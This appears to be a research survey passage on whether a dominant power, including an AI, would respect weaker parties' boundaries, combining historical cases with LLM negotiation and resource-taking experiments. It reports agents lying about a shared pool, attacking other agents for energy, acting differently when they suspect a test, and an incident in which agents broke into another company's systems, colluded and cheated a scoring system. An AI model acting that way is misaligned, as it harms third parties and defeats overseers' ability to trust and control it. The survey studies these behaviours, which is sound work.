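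A strong state can also dominate a weak one in many ways that the norm doesn't prohibit. *The Return of Conquest?* notes that when the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, it overthrew their governments but left their borders in place. Borders therefore offer less protection than the boundaries Critch has in mind, which also surround people's bodies and minds.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has strained the norm against conquest. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted to fight for territory if Russia keeps what it has taken, especially if other countries recognise the transfer. The norm depends partly on what states expect one another to do, so a successful violation could weaken it well beyond Ukraine.

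### Victors that limit their own power

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that restraint can serve a dominant state's own interests. A state that wins a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to build an order they will accept. In his account, the winner builds such an order by agreeing to limits on how it uses its power and joining institutions in which weaker states have a voice. In return, those states cooperate willingly, so the winner spends less on enforcement. If the institutions last, the winner also keeps some of its advantages after its power has declined.

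Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and finds that the leading state showed more restraint in the later ones. After 1945, the United States tied itself to weaker allies through NATO and new institutions for trade and finance. It had other strong reasons for restraint at the time, because it needed its allies' cooperation and faced a rival in the Soviet Union.

In the running case, the argument depends heavily on whether the strong party expects to decline. Suppose it can accept a rule that will also bind whoever is strong later. Under the rule, it gets 85 while it is strong, instead of the 97 it could get by force, and 25 if the parties later swap places, instead of 13. It therefore loses 12 units when it is strong and gains 12 when it is weak. If it is 75 percent likely to be the weaker party later, accepting the rule is worthwhile only if the later period matters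 at least twice as much to it as the present one. If it is no more than 50 percent likely to be weaker, accepting is never worthwhile.

This leaves out the enforcement effort that an agreement saves the strong party, which could be large if that party would otherwise have to govern millions of unwilling people. An AI that could run its own factories and defend them easily would save much less. If it also expected to stay dominant indefinitely, it would see no need for an agreement to protect it in a later decline.

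It is also unclear how tightly these institutions bound the United States. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Council's authorisation. The institutions could not prevent such actions, though they may have made them more likely to anger allies.

### Missing cases and the comparison with AI

Counts of historical treaties make bargaining look more common than it was. They leave out communities that disease or violence destroyed before they could sign one, and land that settlers occupied without a treaty.

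Records of threats can be biased in the opposite direction. Suppose a strong state wants something from 100 weak ones, and 80 of them give way before it makes any public demand. It publicly threatens the other 20, and 12 refuse. A list of public threats would show a failure rate of 60 percent, although the strong state got what it wanted from 88 of the 100.

Selection effects can also make weakness look like an advantage. In a dataset discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, states without nuclear weapons were more likely than nuclear states to make successful threats, and threats succeeded more often against states that had nuclear weapons. The more likely explanation is that weak states threaten strong ones only when they have unusual leverage, not that military weakness helps a state coerce others. Sechser's finding that strong states often fail is therefore weak evidence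 of how often weak ones resist overall.

Even a complete historical record would be an imperfect guide to how a dominant AI would act, because an AI might face none of the limits that past powers faced. The United States needed settlers, soldiers and taxes to expand, and Native nations could inflict serious losses on it for a century. The balance of power usually shifted over decades, which gave weaker peoples time to find allies or adapt. No state has been strong enough to disregard all the others for long. The treaty record suggests that the weaker party gets worse terms as such limits on the stronger party recede.

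The comparison could also be too pessimistic. Native nations held the land that settlers wanted, but an AI might find most of its resources elsewhere. States also have trouble making lasting promises, because governments change and citizens disobey. An AI whose motives people could inspect and whose copies all followed the same policy might be able to make a promise that the United States could not have kept in California, though it would still need a reason to do so.

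## Tests and observed conduct of AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested some of these questions directly by having large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, haggle over prices, share a common pool and compete for scarce energy. A model can do better than the others in such tests because it negotiates better, or because the rules let it take things from them. In the running case, a strong party that was only the better negotiator might get most of the 10 units from joint work, but the weak party could still walk away with its 20. If the strong party could also take things, the 20 would be at risk as well.

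### Better negotiators

In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic had Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market. In two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the much stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, while the median price was $12. Telling a model to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

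Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over 50 products, with five budgets for each. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and three weaker models. The weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more as buyers and earned 7 to 14 percent less as sellers.

Some models also accepted deals that were worse than no deal. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest, sold below cost about 8 percent of the time and exceeded its budget about 12 percent of the time. A boundary-based default would not protect a weak party from making deals like these, because the party could sign away some of its 20 units even if nobody could seize them.

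How well an agent does also depends on its opponent. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 54 percent of the gains as the buyer and 57 percent as the seller against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes a larger gap in a game where each agent announces whether it will order a cheap or an expensive meal and then orders. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. The Llama agent relied on the others' announcements and ordered cheap meals, while the GPT agents ordered expensive ones whatever it announced. A single Claude agent among GPT agents earned exactly as much as they did.

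In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some models what the other side in a negotiation wanted. The models understood these preferences early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final terms.

### Telling a model that it is stronger

Small models' behaviour has changed little when they held the stronger position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house against copies of themselves. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played the basic version 100 times. Shah and colleagues then changed the prompts to make one side strong, with a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, or weak, with a poor alternative and little time. The table shows the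 median price in thousands of dollars when the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Stronger sellers should get higher prices, and stronger buyers should pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini followed either pattern, and only as the buyer. With o4-mini, the strong seller got $8,700 less than the weak one. These results are poor evidence of restraint, because a model that fails to use its leverage may not have understood it.

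Leverage had a clearer effect in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), where it came from market structure. When there was only one seller, prices rose and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The effect was strongest when buyers had no substitute product, as models of outside options predict.

Models also respond to what they are told about their opponents. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models on a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the same of each other, they pick 0. Each model played 50 times each against supposed humans, other AI models and models like itself. For 21 of the models, the typical guess was about 20 against humans and 0 against AI.

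Kim interprets this as self-awareness and a belief that AI is more rational than humans. But people usually pick numbers well above 0 in this game, so a guess of around 20 may just be a sensible response to how people play. The game involves no bargaining and gives no player power over another. The results do suggest that many models would expect humans to reason less deeply than they do, which could affect how hard the models pushed in a negotiation.

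### Power to take

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent the power to take whatever the others left. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and each could normally take up to $30 per round. If less than $12 then remained, the pool was gone for good. Otherwise, the remainder doubled, up to a maximum of $120. An agent earned a point for every $3 it took, and every agent earned a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool.

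In the unequal versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who has the same $30 limit as everyone else, or a "king", who has no limit. In the final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool, and can lie about it. Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. For six of the models, the table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

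| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kings who announced the size of the pool gave a false figure in 94 percent of rounds, and most understated it, which encouraged the others to take less.

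But ruining the pool is a poor way for a king to use its power, even if it cares only about its own score. Suppose the other three take $15 each and leave $75. If the king takes everything, it earns 25 points and the game ends. If it takes $15, it earns 20 points and the pool recovers completely, so it can earn 240 points over 12 rounds, or 245 if it takes everything in the last one.

GPT-4o and o3 came close to this strategy in the runs that lasted. Their kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the final round, when they had no future income to protect. A self-interested strong party behaves the same way in models of repeated trade. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 on average in the first round and ended every run almost immediately. They earned about 24 points from what they took, while each agent earned about 258 in the version with equal agents.

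The kings did not cause every collapse. With o4-mini, the weaker agents took more than a sustainable share every time in the basic king version. They may have been trying to get something before the king took it, but o4-mini also ruined the pool in three of the five runs with equal agents.

Borah repeated the basic king version with neutral names for two of the models, and the change made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's dominant agent still took almost everything and ended all five runs, while GPT-4o's still kept the pool going in all five. GPT-4o-mini had settled on $225,000 for the house whether the seller was strong or weak. For this model at least, an actual opportunity to take resources affected behavior much more than a description of its bargaining position.

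In Borah's games, agents draw from a common pool that is not divided by boundaries. In the human experiment he adapted, kings took an average of $18.16 from a common pool but only $0.63 when the money started as each person's own, though the payoffs were otherwise equivalent. Borah left out the version with private money, so his results do not show whether models would respect ownership in the same way.

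In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents take energy from each other. They placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Each agent used energy every turn and died when it ran out. It could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

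The rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, so the exact figures mean little. Also, neither agent was stronger than the other. But the models behaved very differently when given the same choice under the same rules, so training seems to have a large effect on whether a model takes from others.

*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which agents could rob one another or trade. The agents robbed one another often at first, then moved to agreements in which one obeyed another. The weaker agent may be safer under such an agreement, but it has given up much of what a boundary-based default is meant to protect.

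### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated in August with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated without permission and spent days trying to make the test's scoring system accept cheated answers. The LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, describes one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious. OpenAI itself had disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks,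 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

These agents crossed boundaries to get a good score. They were not rejecting a boundary-based default in a negotiation with Hugging Face, since nobody had offered them a deal. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. At that time, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

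An agent can violate a boundary without considering what it could gain by bargaining with the boundary's owner. A better rule for dividing the gains from cooperation would not stop such an agent. The agent would need to treat the boundary as a limit on how it pursues its task.

### Strategy, habits and suspicion of a test

None of the tested systems was dominant. Borah's kings could take the whole pool only because the rules allowed it, and they had no power over the person who set them. A dominant AI would decide whether to follow any rules at all. The tests also used fairly small numbers of agents and mostly models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of what more capable systems would do.

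It is also hard to tell whether a model is reasoning strategically or following habits from its training. Borah gave six models separate questions about the game. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions about how much to take, but its kings ruined the pool at once in the game. All six models correctly preferred long-term income to an immediate grab at least 92 percent of the time, but most of their kings evidently did not act on what the models could work out. More strategic models might take less in the early rounds but, like the kings of GPT-4o and o3, still take a large share once they no longer need the others.

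Prompts can also produce aggression that is weak evidence of a model's own tendencies. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), an agent prompted to value power chose two others as targets because they had little cash. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places models in simulated nuclear crises. In one scenario, the models read that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". A model that then escalates may just be doing what the scenario seems to call for.

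Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. When Masumori and Ikegami described their simulation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. With so few trials, some of this could be chance. But if a word in the prompt can change whether a model kills another agent for its energy, restraint in an obvious test is weak evidence of restraint when the stakes are real. Aggression in a test is also uncertain evidence, since a model may treat taking from an imaginary agent as harmless. Researchers cannot settle the question by giving a system real dominance, because they might be unable to take it back.
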